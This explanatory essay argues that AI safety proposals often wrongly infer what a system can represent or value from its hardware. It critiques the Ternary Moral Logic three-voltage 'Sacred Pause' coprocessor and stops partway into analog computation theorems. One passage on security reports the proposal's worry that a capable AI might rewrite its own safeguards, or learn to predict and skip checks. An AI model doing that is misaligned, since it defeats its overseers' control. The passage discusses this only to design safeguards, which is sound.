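# Confusing physical substrate with semantic properties in AI safety proposals

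## What the error is and the terms needed to judge it

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or behaviour that their makers did not intend. Most proposals concern how developers train, test or supervise a system. A smaller number concern its substrate, meaning whatever physically carries out the computation, such as silicon transistors, gears, light or neurons. These proposals infer a semantic property from the substrate, meaning what the system can represent, what its internal states mean, or what it values.

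Some arguments from a system's physical properties to its semantic properties are sound. The faulty ones have the form "because the hardware has physical property P, the system can (or cannot) represent, mean or value S", with no explanation of how P is relevant to S.

The error can make people feel safer than they should. Suppose an engineer writes that computer chips are binary, that an AI running on them must therefore treat every moral question as a yes or a no, and that the solution is a different kind of chip. The proposal is reassuring because it offers a part that people can buy. Its premise is roughly true, since each element of an ordinary chip settles into one of two states. But a row of these elements can represent a number with as many digits as the storage allows, so a program on a binary chip can record the chance of some harm as 0.37 and weigh it against a benefit. The engineer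 assumes without argument that because each element has only two states, the whole system's moral judgments must also be limited to two values.

Suppose a sceptic writes that an AI is only switching voltages, so it cannot have goals, and nobody need worry about the goals it might pursue. Again the premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An aircraft's autopilot also only switches voltages, and it holds the aircraft at a chosen altitude through gusts and changes of weight. The sceptic may still be right about a particular AI, but the evidence would have to come from its behaviour and the processes that produce it. The argument also depends on what "goal" means. In what follows, a system's values are the outcomes its behaviour reliably steers towards and the considerations it weighs in choosing, with no claim that it feels anything. A sceptic who means a felt desire is making a claim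 about consciousness, which needs a separate argument.

Hardware often does matter to safety, because it affects how fast a system runs and how easily someone can copy it. It can also affect how useful a representation is. Dennett and Kinsbourne give an example in a 1992 paper on how the brain keeps track of time. A message that a missile left its silo at 6:04:23.678 may stay accurate forever, yet by 6:05 it may be useless to anyone hoping to intercept the missile. An engineer who rejects a slow circuit for that job argues from a physical property, but through steps that can be checked: the circuit is slow, so the message arrives late, so the interceptor stays on the ground. The two faulty arguments are missing the middle steps.

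### Five levels, in two thermostats

Arguments from hardware to meaning usually jump over several levels of description. A thermostat is simple enough to show them all.

Two thermostats each keep a room near 20 °C. Each turns the furnace on when the room falls below 19 °C, turns it off above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The first contains a bimetal strip, which is two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room warms or cools and opens or closes an electrical contact. A small magnet holds the contact until the strip pulls hard enough, which produces the gap between 19 and 21. The second thermostat contains an electronic sensor and a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. Its program compares each reading with two stored numbers and switches the furnace accordingly.

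| Level | What one asks | Bimetal strip | Microcontroller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | What is the matter doing? | The strip has a certain curvature | Certain voltages stand in the memory cells |
| Encoding | Which symbols or numbers go with which physical states? | Each curvature goes with a number of degrees | Above 2.5 volts counts as 1, below as 0; the row 00010011 counts as 19 |
| Computation | Which rules lead from state to state? | Low: on. High: off. Between: no change | The same |
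| Content | What do the states represent? | The temperature of the room | The same |
| Values | Which outcome does the behaviour steer towards? | A room between 19 and 21 degrees | The same |

The devices differ in physical state and encoding but agree in every row below, so we cannot infer the lower rows from the material.

People often confuse the first two levels, and the word "binary" encourages this. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, remarked that strictly speaking no machine jumps from one definite state to another, because everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through intermediate positions, and it is a "convenient fiction" that it must be either on or off. The voltages in a chip also pass through intermediate values. "Binary" describes the rule engineers use to sort those voltages, so the engineer with the yes-or-no chip was already talking about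 an encoding. "Analog" and "digital" also describe encodings. In an analog machine, a continuously varying physical quantity, such as the curvature of the strip, stands for a number. In a digital machine, the encoding groups ranges of the quantity into separate symbols.

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, defines the level of computation more exactly. A physical system implements a computation when its physical states can be mapped to the computation's formal states so that the physical states reliably cause one another in the pattern the formal rules specify. The thermostat has two internal states, "furnace on" and "furnace off", and three possible inputs, "low", "between" and "high". That makes six rules, one for each pairing of state and input. A device implements this computation only if it would follow all six, including those for pairings that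 don't occur on a given day.

The last condition answers the worry that, because people choose the encoding, a clever enough choice might let any object compute anything. The philosopher John Searle argued that one could see a wall as running the word processor Wordstar. Chalmers replies that matching up a list of states after the event is too easy a test, and that the wall would also have to respond correctly to every input it might have received. For a machine of 1,000 parts with ten possible values each, there are at least 10<sup>1000</sup> such conditions, and the chance that an arbitrary object meets them all is less than one in (10<sup>1000</sup>)<sup>10<sup>1000</sup></sup>. Every physical thing implements some trivial computation, but very few implement a given complicated one, and whether a certain machine does is a matter of fact.

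Chalmers deliberately left meaning out of this definition. Suppose a plumber takes the microcontroller out of the thermostat, connects it to a depth gauge in a water tank, and connects its output to a pump. The chip still follows the same six rules, and the row 00010011 still counts as 19, but that row now represents 19 centimetres of water. The content changed because the surroundings did, while the chip and its program stayed the same. There are several rival theories of what ties a state to the thing it represents. *Biorepresentations* (2008), a neuroscientist's post on a philosophy blog, takes the fairly permissive view that even the bimetal strip represents temperature, because mechanisms further along use it to control the heating. The post concedes that some readers will find this too broad.

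A system's values can likewise change while the content of its representations stays the same. If a programmer swaps the two commands, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is warm and off when it is cold. The readings still represent the temperature exactly as before, but the device now drives the room away from 20 degrees. The original and swapped versions differ physically, because a few memory cells hold different charges, and this example is compatible with the view that all the physical facts together determine what a machine does. But both versions are digital, binary, electrical and made of silicon. These are the kind of properties cited in the faulty arguments, and because both versions share them, they cannot explain why one heats a cold room and the other does not.

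It is debatable how much a thermostat can teach us about values. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) held that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if done conservatively. The philosopher Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, saw something wrong with doing this for a thermostat, because one mechanism explains everything the device does. A description of the switch can therefore replace all talk of what it is trying to achieve. That seems right, and it limits what the example can show. The two thermostats show that changing the material need not change the steering, and that the steering can be reversed in the same material. They give no reason to credit any machine with values richer than a set point. Better evidence for richer values would be a system that reaches the same outcome by many different routes,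 so that no single mechanism explains its behaviour.

### Vehicle and content

The error is most often a confusion between what philosophers call the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the representation, and the content is what that state represents. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes the vehicle as the part that has causal powers and produces behaviour.

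Outside computing, hardly anyone confuses the physical properties of a representation with what it represents. The word "red" still means red when it is printed in black ink. Dennett and Kinsbourne point out that a person can shout "softly, on tiptoe" at the top of their lungs, and that there are gigantic pictures of microscopic objects. Their longest example concerns time. Britain and the United States signed a treaty, but news of it travelled too slowly to prevent the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815. The signing took place on day 1 and the battle on day 15. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine a British commander in Calcutta who hears of the battle on day 35 and of the treaty on day 40. The letters arrive in the opposite order to the events they describe, but the commander can work out the order of events from the dates in the letters.

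Millikan (1991), in *Perceptual Content and Fregean Myth*, recalls a small daughter who woke in her mother's bed and announced, "Mommy, I saw your dream!" The child thought the dream was her mother's because it was in her mother's bed. The paper argues that philosophers who know about this kind of confusion and try to avoid it still make subtler versions of it. It would not be surprising to find it in technical proposals too, since most of their writers have had no reason to learn the distinction between physical substrate and semantic properties.

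Hurley (1998) writes in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*: "We shouldn't confuse properties represented in content with properties of vehicles of content." Hurley adds that the mistake also runs in reverse, and the two invented arguments fit the two directions fairly well. The engineer projects a property of the vehicle into the content, concluding that moral judgments must have two values because each element has two conditions. The sceptic expects a property of the whole system to show up in the vehicle, finds nothing among the voltages that resembles a goal, and concludes that there is none. Hurley's own target was an argument of the second kind. Some philosophers held that because thoughts are structured like sentences, the brain processes behind them must be too, and that a neural network without such internal structure could only mimic thought. Hurley replied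 that the structure might come from the network's interactions with a world full of language, with no copy of it inside the network.

The distinction allows some inferences from vehicle to content, and Dennett and Kinsbourne describe one that is good. Two film frames show a spot in different positions, and whether a viewer sees it move left or right depends on which frame arrives first. Early on, the visual system must keep the timing of its signals accurate, because their order determines what they come to represent. Once a local circuit has registered "from left to right", the result can travel through the brain with imprecise timing and no loss of content. Here a property of the vehicle, the order of the signals, fixes the content through a mechanism that one can describe and test.

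### Universality and Turing's remark on electricity

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing rejected an argument from substrate. People attached importance to the fact that modern computers and the nervous system were both electrical. Turing called this a superstition and offered Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine as a counterexample. Babbage planned the machine in the nineteenth century but never completed it. It was to be entirely mechanical, with wheels and cards for storage, and it already contained all the essential ideas of a digital computer. Since the engine was not electrical, and since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, Turing concluded that the use of electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance".

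In Turing's account, electricity matters for speed. Brains and computers both use it because both need fast signalling, and Babbage's mechanical engine would have run about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer, itself one of the slower machines of its day. Chemical processes matter in the nervous system at least as much as electrical ones, and some computers of the time stored their data as sound. Turing advised anyone seeking a real likeness between brains and computers to look for "mathematical analogies of function".

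The equivalence that Turing relied on is universality, a computer's ability to emulate any other digital computer, given enough time and memory. Emulating a machine means reproducing its input-output behaviour and its internal steps, whatever the two machines are made of. The idea goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. Above a modest level of complexity, a machine needs only more storage to handle a harder task, because it can read a description of another machine as data and carry out what that machine would have done. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* explains that this was unexpected because more complex tasks might seem to need more complex machines.

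In his 1950 paper, Turing gives the reasoning for what he called discrete-state machines, which can usefully be treated as clicking from one definite state to the next. A wheel with three positions is such a machine, and the Manchester computer, with about 2<sup>165,000</sup> states, was another. A table can describe the behaviour of any such machine by listing the state and output that follow from each state and input. A digital computer can look up entries in a table, so if it has the table for another machine, it can work out step by step everything that machine would do.

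Turing required that the emulating computer have enough storage, a new program for each machine it mimics, and enough speed if it must mimic them in real time. The result covers only machines that the table can describe. Whether analog machines can do something beyond any such table is a separate dispute. Within those limits, universality is a mathematical result, and it counts against any proposal that claims one digital chip can represent things that other digital chips cannot.

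### Multiple realizability

Discussions of universality often include a broader and less certain idea, multiple realizability. A kind of thing is multiply realizable if different materials or mechanisms can carry out the function that makes it what it is. Mousetraps are the standard example. A spring trap, a glue board and a cage have little in common physically, but they all catch mice.

Multiple realizability entered the philosophy of mind in 1967, when Hilary Putnam used it against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ greatly. It would be remarkable if the same physical-chemical condition occurred in all of them whenever they were in pain and never otherwise. Much of the idea's appeal came from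 computers. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, notes that no single physical process occurs in all possible hardware when software copies a file.

The evidence from living creatures is more contested than it once was. Some of the objections in Polger's survey concern the cases themselves. In one famous experiment, scientists redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. Two kinds of tissue seemed to perform the same function. Critics answered that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that the rerouted tissue had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so perhaps the functions were less alike, and the tissues less different, than the argument required. Other philosophers accept that different materials can perform the same function but deny that this proves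 much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid, yet physicists still explain it in terms of what the molecules are doing.

Multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can have the same property, is better supported for some properties than for others. It is very well supported for computations, because engineers run the same program on different hardware every day. For pain, memory or sight it is a hypothesis, so a reviewer of a safety proposal who dismisses a claim about brains by saying that minds are multiply realizable is assuming what the other side disputes.

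### The emulation test

Universality suggests a quick check on any argument that attributes a semantic power to special hardware. Does the argument still work if an ordinary computer emulates that hardware? If not, which physical property does the emulation lack?

The engineer proposes a new chip to cure yes-or-no ethics. If each of its elements has ten possible states, an ordinary binary computer can represent each element with four bits, which have sixteen combinations. A program can then update these groups of bits by the new chip's rules, one step at a time. The emulation will reach any graded moral judgment the new chip would reach, though probably more slowly. So if the new chip can make graded judgments, a binary computer can too, and the claim that binary chips force yes-or-no ethics is false. The engineer may answer that the emulation wastes time and electricity, which may well be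 true, but the proposal would then be about running costs rather than ethics.

An argument can fail the test and still be right, because many properties do disappear under emulation. Chalmers distinguishes these from organizational invariants, which are properties that survive any change to a system that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. Flying is not an organizational invariant, because it depends on height. Digestion is not one either, because metal parts that copied the causal pattern of a stomach would not break down food. Similarly, a computer model of a hurricane contains no wind. When a safety argument depends on a property that is not invariant, its author can say which one, and others can then ask whether that property leads to the promised result.

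If a system's values are what its behaviour steers towards, an emulation preserves them as long as it also preserves the system's links to the world. A laptop emulating the microcontroller holds the room between 19 and 21 degrees if it has the same sensor and furnace and runs fast enough to keep up with the weather, but it can't heat the room without a connection to the furnace. Chalmers makes a similar exception for knowledge, which depends partly on what is true in the surroundings.

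This agreement does not extend to conscious experience. Chalmers argues that it too is an organizational invariant, so a faithful enough emulation of a brain would have it. Harnad (2012) replies in *The causal topography of cognition* that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. If a safety argument needs its machine to feel something, the test can establish that feeling is the property at stake, but Chalmers and Harnad disagree about whether an emulation would lack it.

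## Does a third voltage level let a machine represent uncertainty?

The engineer who wanted to fix yes-or-no ethics with a different chip is hypothetical, but people do publish this argument. In the usual version, the new chip has three voltage levels instead of two, and the third represents doubt. The most developed example is Ternary Moral Logic, a framework by the independent researcher Lev Goukassian, which would place a three-level circuit between an AI model and whatever the model controls. The case for it depends heavily on the word "binary", which has at least three meanings in this debate.

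### Three meanings of "binary"

A code is binary if it has two symbols, a logic is binary if every statement in it is either true or false, and a decision is binary if it offers two options, such as allowing or blocking a payment. Writers often treat these as one property. *Splicing Ternary Logic into Context Evaluation*, a proposal on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists safe or unsafe, true or false, and 1 or 0 together under the heading of "binary reductionism". *From Soft Law to Hard Code*, which Goukassian's project published under the name FractonicMind, starts from the principle of classical logic that every proposition is true or false, and within a few lines moves on to how people build machines.

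None of these properties implies another. A text file that contains the word "maybe" is stored as ones and zeros. The statement "the forecast gives a 40 percent chance of rain" is either true or false, although it reports an uncertainty. In most criminal courts, a jury that finds the evidence inconclusive must still convict or acquit, and a rule about the burden of proof determines which. Both thermostats described earlier distinguish three ranges of temperature but have only two settings for the furnace. A three-level computer could run a program that only approves or rejects loans.

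FractonicMind's *Ternary Logic (TL) as AML Enforcement Architecture*, which concerns checks for money laundering, objects that banks' current systems force a score such as "70% suspicious" into a choice between allow and deny. That complaint may well be fair, but a binary computer has already calculated and stored the 70 percent. The bank's procedure limits the options to two, and the bank could add a third, "hold for an analyst", without buying any hardware.

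### How many bits it takes to replace a trit

If a wire has *k* distinguishable voltage levels, *n* such wires have *k<sup>n</sup>* possible states. One two-level wire has two states, which is too few for "yes", "no" and "don't know", but two of them have four, which is enough. A machine can therefore represent uncertainty without a third voltage level, and the choice between two and three levels is a matter of hardware efficiency.

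A trit is a digit with three possible values. Replacing *n* trits with *m* bits requires 2<sup>m</sup> to be at least 3<sup>n</sup>, so *m* must be at least *n* × log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.585*n*. Nine trits have 19,683 states, so they need fifteen bits, which have 32,768 states, because fourteen have only 16,384. *This One Goes up to Three* (2025) describes a Python program that emulates a simple ternary processor with nine-trit numbers running from about −9,841 to +9,841. Packing trits together can bring the number of bits per trit close to the theoretical minimum. Five trits have 243 states and an eight-bit byte has 256, so five trits fit in one byte at 1.6 bits each, about 1 percent more than the minimum.

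Quanta Magazine's *How Base 3 Computing Beats Binary* (2024) introduces ternary as another way of writing numbers, alongside decimal and binary. Ternary has some advantages. In balanced ternary, whose digits are −1, 0 and 1, a number needs no separate sign, and inverting every digit negates it. Hackaday's *Ternary RISC Processor Achieves Non-Binary Computing Via FPGA* (2023) gives these as reasons for the 5500FP, a ternary processor by Claudio Lorenzo La Rosa that runs on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip made of ordinary binary circuits. A three-level bus would also need about 37 percent fewer wires than a binary one of the same capacity. But three-level parts are harder to build. Setun, the Soviet ternary computer of 1958, used two magnetic components for each ternary digit, according to Scientific American's *This Number System Beats Binary, But Most Computers Can’t Use It*. An engineer can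 weigh all these points about efficiency without mentioning ethics.

### Kleene's "unknown" in pairs of bits

Reasoning with a third truth value doesn't require three-level circuits. An example is the three-valued logic that the American logician Stephen Kleene described in 1938, in which a statement can be true, false or undefined, which can be read here as "unknown". "A and B" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one part is false, and unknown otherwise. "Unknown and false" is therefore false, because the whole statement is false whether the unknown part turns out to be true or false.

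A pair of bits can represent each truth value. The first bit means "known to be false" and the second means "known to be true", so 01 is true, 10 is false and 00 is unknown. To work out "A and B", a circuit sends the first bits through an ordinary OR gate and the second bits through an ordinary AND gate.

| A | B | A and B | A in bits | B in bits | Result in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 01 | 01 | 01 |
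| true | unknown | unknown | 01 | 00 | 00 |
| true | false | false | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| unknown | true | unknown | 00 | 01 | 00 |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| unknown | false | false | 00 | 10 | 10 |
| false | true | false | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| false | unknown | false | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| false | false | false | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Negation is even simpler, since the circuit only swaps the two bits. The remaining pattern, 11, would mean "known to be true and known to be false". In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic that uses such a value when one source affirms something and another denies it. Two binary wires can therefore distinguish "no evidence" from "conflicting evidence", which a single three-level wire cannot do.

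The designer also has to choose the table, because the chip doesn't determine it. There are 19,683 ways to fill the table's nine results with three values, and a three-level chip is compatible with all of them. Kleene described a second, "weak" version in which any unknown part makes the whole unknown. The choice matters for safety because if one check on an action returns "refuse" and another returns "can't tell", the table above gives a refusal, while the weak version gives a pause.

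### "Unknown" on ordinary machines

Binary computers have handled missing knowledge for decades. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, marks a missing value as NULL. If a patient's age is NULL, the condition "age is over 65" is neither true nor false but unknown, and SQL combines it with other conditions using three-valued logic. A search returns only the rows for which the condition is true, so it omits this patient. A CHECK constraint, a rule about what may enter the database, rejects a record only if the condition is false, so it accepts the same patient. The results differ because the designers of SQL chose different rules for searches and constraints.

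Chip designers use similar logic. In Verilog, a language for describing circuits, each simulated wire can be 0, 1, Z (disconnected) or X (unknown). A memory cell that hasn't been reset yet holds X. An AND gate with inputs X and 0 gives 0, as in Kleene's table. Verilog's standard interface to other programs encodes each of the four values as two ordinary bits, so engineers can use a binary computer to reason about unknown values in another binary machine.

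A probability is usually more useful than a third truth value. The standard binary format for fractions stores 0.5 exactly, and 0.37 or 0.001 to about sixteen significant figures. "Unknown" lumps all of these together. It also doesn't record how statements are related. If a coin is hidden under a cup, Kleene's logic treats "heads" and "not heads" as unknown, so it also treats "heads and not heads" as unknown, although that is certainly false. Similarly, an SQL search for patients whose age either is or is not 65 leaves out those whose age is missing. A program that works with probabilities can assign the contradiction a probability of zero. A single probability of 0.5 could reflect either a thousand tosses of a fair coin or complete ignorance, but a program can store the number of observations next to it.

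### What Ternary Moral Logic proposes

Goukassian set out the framework in a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics* and has since published many reports on it, as well as a related framework, Ternary Logic, aimed mainly at finance. Both frameworks sort proposed actions into three states. FractonicMind's *Hardware-Enforceable Ethical Governance* assigns a voltage to each state.

| State | Meaning | Voltage | What happens to the action |
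|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Proceed | 1.1 V (full) | It goes ahead, and the system logs it |
| 0 | Sacred Pause | 0.55 V (half) | It waits for further deliberation |
| −1 | Refuse | 0 V | The circuit blocks it, and the system logs a reason |

The encoding has two boundaries, at a quarter and three quarters of the full voltage. The circuits have no central clock. Each stage waits for valid data, and the half-voltage state, called NULL, means that none have arrived.

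The plan leaves the AI model on its usual hardware. In FractonicMind's *Hardware Enforceability of the "Sacred Pause" in Artificial Superintelligence*, the model runs on a standard binary GPU and proposes an action. A separate ternary coprocessor sits between the GPU and the channel that carries out actions, and the action passes only if the coprocessor's result is +1. Goukassian (2026), in *A Ternary Logic Hardware Proposal for Democratic AI Governance*, stresses that the ternary part works alongside binary systems rather than replacing them.

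The length of the pause varies across the project's reports. FractonicMind's *Ternary Moral Logic Integration with Advanced AI Systems* sets it at 500 milliseconds and considers that enough for ethical evaluation. FractonicMind's technical note of April 2026, *Ternary Logic as Constitutional Substrate*, allows at most 100 milliseconds for an AI model's outputs and 72 hours for supply-chain checks. The coprocessor design has the hardware wait indefinitely. FractonicMind's overview of the framework, *Ternary Moral Logic*, allows up to 30 seconds for human review. The differences matter because half a second is enough to write a secure log entry, which is what Goukassian uses 300 to 500 milliseconds for in the 2026 proposal, but nobody can read and judge a difficult case in that time.

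In the technical note, FractonicMind models the process as an intention, then a hold, then either a commitment or a rejection, and requires every hold to end in one of those two. The third state therefore postpones a two-option decision. Someone still has to specify what happens when the time runs out, and that rule will probably affect safety more than the voltage does.

### The claim that binary systems cannot say "I don't know"

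FractonicMind argues for three levels on the grounds that a binary system "lacks a physical state to represent" not knowing, so in a morally ambiguous case it must round its answer to either an action or a block. Goukassian makes the same claim about a single component in the 2026 proposal, arguing that a binary gate can only proceed or refuse.

This is true of one wire at one moment, since a wire with two levels cannot carry three messages. But the conclusion is about a whole system with billions of wires, and two wires are enough to carry three messages. The argument infers that a machine with a two-symbol code can only make two-option decisions, and the stored score of 70 percent in the banking example already shows why that doesn't follow. FractonicMind illustrates the claim with an interactive chart of error rates in ambiguous cases. On any hardware, a system that is allowed to abstain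 will make fewer forced errors than one that isn't, so a comparison of this kind can support giving the system a third option but not giving the chip a third voltage level.

In the coprocessor design, a binary GPU analyses the situation. If binary hardware could not represent doubt, the GPU could not signal that a case was doubtful, and the coprocessor would have nothing to act on.

The half-voltage level also doesn't inherently mean doubt. In the circuit family the proposal uses, this level, called NULL, appears between consecutive items of data to clear the circuit for the next one. A circuit that adds up a grocery bill passes through it thousands of times. FractonicMind also acknowledges that verifying such a chip is a problem because the absence of a signal might indicate either a normal hold or a jammed circuit. A voltmeter would show the same 0.55 volts whether the machine was pausing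 over a moral question, was between two sums, or had broken down.

### Running the proposal on binary hardware

The project's own reports largely answer the emulation test by describing how to represent the three states on binary hardware. FractonicMind does this with the two-bit encoding used above for Kleene's logic, with 00 for pause, 01 for proceed and 10 for refuse. The report with the 500-millisecond pause describes the same approach in circuits, with NULL as 00 on a pair of ordinary two-level wires. *Constitutional Silicon* (Goukassian, 2026), a slide deck from July, includes a phase of the project that can run "on current binary hardware via firmware semaphores", meaning flags in the low-level software that controls a device. FractonicMind recommends early adoption "even with software emulation". The project's log format records the state as +1, 0 or −1 in a text file.

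By the proposal's own account, then, the claim that a binary machine can't represent the pause is false. FractonicMind's *Hardware Enforceability in Advanced AI* makes a weaker objection, that emulation is possible but brings unacceptable delay, memory use and security risks.

The memory claim is the easiest to check. The April note gives the overhead of storing each trit in two bits as 100 percent, which assumes that a trit holds no more information than a bit. Because a trit holds more, the overhead is actually 26 percent, and packing five trits into a byte reduces it to about 1 percent.

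Goukassian's 2026 proposal cites an energy penalty of about 15.2 times for running ternary logic on binary chips. In FractonicMind's *Mandated Ternary Architectures*, this figure comes from comparing an emulated ternary multiply-and-add, which uses 76 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), with a plain binary one, which uses 5. The same source estimates 10 to 20 femtojoules for real ternary hardware, so emulation would use about four to eight times as much energy as the proposed chip. The total of 76 also assumes that memory traffic uses 6 femtojoules, but the source lists 6 picojoules, a thousand times as much.

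A second estimate, from FractonicMind's *Mandated Ternary Hardware Implementation of Ternary Logic*, puts the energy of one pause decision at 11.6 femtojoules in dedicated hardware and 750.5 in software. Of the software total, 500 comes from a call to the logging system and 200 from switching between programs. Neither depends on the number of voltage levels, and the hardware total includes no logging. The comparison mostly measures the advantage of a dedicated circuit over general software, which a dedicated binary circuit would also have. The software decision takes up to 10 microseconds, which is one fifty-thousandth of a 500-millisecond pause.

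That last report, the project's unusually frank assessment of its own plan, contains most of the case against building the chip. It finds that native ternary gates need 2.5 to 6 times the area and 2 to 5 times the energy of binary equivalents, and that three-state memory cells have no demonstrated advantage over existing cells that store several bits.

FractonicMind concludes the coprocessor report by claiming that the hardware would have "physically experienced" ethical hesitation, which might be thought to be another property that emulation loses. This is a claim about consciousness, and the description of the circuit gives no reason to believe it, since a lift also waits for a signal when nobody has pressed a button.

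### Whether software can be bypassed from below

Goukassian's best argument is about security. A permission check in software is a set of instructions in memory, and someone who controls a lower layer, such as the operating system or the firmware, can alter or skip them. The project's reports add two threats specific to AI. A sufficiently capable system might rewrite its own safeguards, and a system trained for speed might learn to predict the result of a check and skip the check. The proposed answer is a physically separate module with a fixed function and its own power supply, placed so that every command to the outside world must pass through it.

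This is a serious argument, but the protection comes from the checking circuit's separation and fixed function, not from a third voltage level. A gate with a single two-level control wire can provide the same protection. The gate blocks the action at 0 volts and allows it at 1.1 volts. The wire starts at 0 and rises only after a separate checking circuit has finished and approved the action. It stays at 0 during both a refusal and a pause, because the equipment must not move in either case. A second wire can record whether the case is still open. An attacker who can only rewrite the main processor's software cannot raise the control wire in either this design or the ternary one. If the attacker can reach the wire itself, both designs fail.

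Several parts of the proposal already work in binary. Its central rule, "No Log = No Action", appears in FractonicMind's sample code as a test with two branches. If the log entry is verified, the action runs; otherwise, the system halts. In *Constitutional Silicon*, the gate is a Muller C-element, a standard circuit whose output changes only when its inputs agree. Engineers normally build it with two-level signals, so a binary circuit can hold its state while it waits for its inputs to agree.

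The third level might even weaken the gate. With levels at 0, 0.55 and 1.1 volts, neighbouring levels are half as far apart as in a binary circuit with the same supply, so less electrical noise can turn one into another. Some versions of the proposal store the state in memristors, components that keep a set electrical resistance when the power is off. According to FractonicMind, the middle resistance, which encodes the pause, has a spread of 20 to 40 percent around its average and can drift on its own into either neighbouring state, one of which encodes "proceed".

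### What makes a case count as uncertain

If someone builds the coprocessor and it works perfectly, it will pause whenever it receives a 0. Whether it pauses when it should then depends on which cases produce a 0.

Software can easily detect some of the triggers in the April note by comparing stored values: a missing required field, an out-of-date data feed, or two sources that contradict each other. Holding an action in these cases is sensible. The moral cases are harder. In the framework overview, FractonicMind forces the pause when a confidence score falls between the thresholds for refusal and permission. FractonicMind's *From Principle to Practice* likewise places an "Ethical Uncertainty Score" before the pause. In both, a number comes first and the ternary state summarises it. Goukassian's *Sacred Pause* lists implementations of the Ethical Uncertainty Score among the contributions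 the project needs from outside developers.

A simple calculation shows how much the score and the thresholds determine. Let *p* be the estimated chance that an action is harmful. Let *H* be the cost if a harmful action goes ahead, *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one, and *c* the cost of pausing for a review that always reaches the right answer. On average, acting costs *pH*, refusing costs (1 − *p*)*B*, and pausing costs *c*. Pausing is the cheapest option when

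*c*/*H* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*B*.

If *H* is 100, *B* is 10 and *c* is 2, the system should pause for any *p* between 0.02 and 0.8. If *c* rises to 10, the system should not pause for any value of *p*. A delay might be that harmful when a car is about to hit something, but hardly ever for a bank transfer. Goukassian considers the objection that a pause could lead to deaths and answers that such situations need the most rigorous audit trail. That is a reason to keep a record, but it doesn't explain why the action should wait.

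The estimate *p* comes from the AI model or from another program like it. In the overview's diagram, the fast processing lane runs the model and calculates +1, 0 or −1 within 2 milliseconds. If the model is confidently wrong and gives a harmful action a *p* of 0.01, the result is +1 and the coprocessor lets the action through. To stop attackers from flooding the system with ambiguous requests, FractonicMind also limits each user to ten pauses a minute and changes the confidence thresholds when pauses exceed 15 percent of traffic. The same request could then produce a pause at one time and not at another, even though the chip and voltages are the same. FractonicMind concedes that the hardware can enforce a specification but cannot guarantee that the specification captures the values people intended.

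Researchers could test whether the pause occurs in the right cases without using ternary hardware. They would collect difficult requests, have people judge which ones deserve a second look, and compare those judgments with the model's scores.

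## Can analog hardware compute what digital hardware cannot?

A chip with three or ten voltage levels is still digital, so an ordinary computer can emulate it. Analog machines are a harder case because Turing's argument for universality relied on a finite table of a machine's states. An analog machine's voltages can take any value within a range, so no finite table can list all its states. Some mathematicians have proved that an idealised analog machine can solve problems that no digital computer can, and they draw conclusions about the hardware that trustworthy AI will need. Their theorems are correct, but it is disputed whether a real machine could come close enough to the ideal for the theorems to apply.

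### The theorems of Boche, Fono and Kutyniok

Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok study inverse problems, in which one recovers an object from indirect measurements. A CT scanner, for example, sends X-rays through a body from many directions, and a program works out the picture from what comes through. Write the unknown picture as a list *x* of *N* numbers. The scanner supplies *m* measurements,

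*y* = *Ax* + *e*,

where *A* is a table of numbers describing the scanner and *e* is noise. There are usually fewer measurements than unknowns, so many pictures fit. A common method, basis pursuit, considers every picture that fits the measurements to within a tolerance ε and picks the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This favours simple pictures, in which most of the numbers are zero.

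*Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) proves that no digital program can solve such problems in general. Its model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which has unlimited time and memory, so a faster chip would not help. For a fixed tolerance between 0 and 1/4, no program can take every *A* and *y* of a given size and return a solution to whatever accuracy the user requests. The proof uses a set of whole numbers for which no program can decide membership. Boche and colleagues construct a sequence of imaging problems, one for each whole number, whose solutions reveal which numbers belong to the set. A program that solved all the imaging problems could therefore decide membership in the set, which is impossible.

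*Inverse Problems Are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022), by the same three, gives the opposite result for a Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine, a mathematical model of a computer that stores real numbers exactly, even those with infinitely many digits, and adds, multiplies or compares two of them in one step. On such a machine, a single algorithm solves basis pursuit for every *A*, *y* and tolerance, as long as the numbers are real rather than complex. The proof turns the task into minimizing a polynomial over a region defined by other polynomials, a problem for which an algorithm already existed.

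A later paper by the same three, *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints* (2025), extends the argument to trustworthy AI. Rules such as the European AI Act demand trustworthy systems without defining the term exactly. Boche and colleagues start from "algorithmic transparency", the requirement that the factors determining an algorithm's result be visible to users, operators, legislators and other people it affects. Under their minimum technical condition, an implementation is transparent if putting the algorithm on a given machine does not change the function it computes.

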